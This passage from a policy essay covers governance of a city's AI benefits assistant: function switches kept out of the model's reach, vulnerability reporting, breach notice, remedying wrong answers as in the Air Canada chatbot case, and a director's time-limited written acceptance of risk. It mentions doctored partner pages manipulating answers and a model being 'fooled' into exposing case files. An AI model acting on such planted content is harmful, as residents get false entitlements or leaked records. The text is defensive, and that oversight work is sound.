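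When a signal appears, an employee should be able to switch off one function without closing the whole service. The assistant needs separate switches for the case lookup, the partner pages and all model-written answers, built into ordinary server software where the model cannot operate them. The employee on duty should be allowed to use them immediately, even at night, but turning a function back on should require a test and a second person's agreement. The city should try every switch twice a year, because a switch may fail if the supplier has rebuilt the function since the switch was last used.

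Outsiders often notice a problem first. Carroll and Curry reported finding no public contact for security reports at Paradox.ai and having to email people more or less at random. The city should publish an address for such reports, promise not to pursue people who test in good faith within stated limits, and reply within a few days. Residents need something simpler, such as a button marked "This answer is wrong" under every reply. The supplier should pass reports about the model to the provider and reports about a doctored page to the partner organisation.

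If case records leak, the GDPR generally gives the city 72 hours after it learns of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The city must also tell the affected residents without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Preparing both letters in advance saves employees time after a breach, when they are busiest.

Correcting a false answer is harder than correcting a web page, because the city has to find out who received it. The logs show which answers drew on an altered passage, and the city can write to residents who were logged in. It can't contact anonymous visitors, but it can put a notice in the chat and on the application form, and accept late applications from people who relied on the wrong date.

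Those people need a way to prove what the assistant told them, such as the screenshot Moffatt had. The city could give each answer a reference number and keep the answer, its date and its sources for a year, while still deleting the resident's own words after thirty days. An answer can repeat private details from the question, so software should remove those details before storing it.

The city should also give employees the authority to remedy the harm caused by a chatbot's mistakes. In February 2023, a year before the tribunal's decision, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The update would help later passengers, but Moffatt still had no refund.

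### The decision to accept what remains

Under the clause, the director of the benefits office accepts the remaining risk in writing. The director is a sensible choice because they answer for what happens to claimants and can take a function out of service. The supplier should not sign, since it earns money when the service stays on. Security staff and the data protection officer should give written advice, and the director must give reasons for rejecting it. For a risk that could expose thousands of files, the city might also require its chief executive to sign.

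The director should decide path by path and have these documents at hand:

- all test reports, including failed runs, with the highest success rate that each result still allows
- the register, with the source of every likelihood
- incidents, complaints and wrongful refusals since the last decision
- results of the latest switch-off drill
- known weaknesses that nobody has fixed, and what fixing them would cost

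The acceptance should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if an attack succeeds or if the model, the tools or the kinds of source change. The clause allows twelve months at most, and some paths should have a shorter limit. In the invented register, the director could accept the risk of embarrassing answers and cost floods for a year, because the city can absorb both. Six months would be more suitable for false entitlement statements, provided the daily check questions are running and the office accepts late applications from residents whom the assistant misled.

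Case disclosure needs a different rule. The director can accept that an unknown programming mistake may exist, since no test can exclude one. But a known way to open another resident's file is a defect, and the lookup should stay off until the supplier has repaired it. The residents whose files could be opened never agreed to that risk, and they keep the same rights even if the director accepts it.

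Help Net Security reports that the project leads behind the OWASP list advise building a system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". If something important would break, and neither ordinary software nor a careful human check can prevent it, the city should remove the function. One such function would be letting the model decide who qualifies for housing allowance. A calculator that applies the official income limits gives the same result for the same inputs, and a persuasive message can't change its rules.

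The city can also take some small tasks away from the model. For example, it can put deadlines in a table that an employee updates and ordinary software displays. Suppose the table costs €5,000 a year to maintain and prevents a quarter of the €48,000 in losses from wrong answers. It would save residents €12,000, and an attacker who altered a partner page could no longer change the displayed dates. The model would still explain what counts as income or which documents to send, because residents benefit more there from asking in their own words.

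Switch-off drills can show whether a function is worth its risk. If the city turns off the partner pages for a week and hardly anyone asks a question that the city's own pages don't cover, the director has a good reason to leave the partner pages off.
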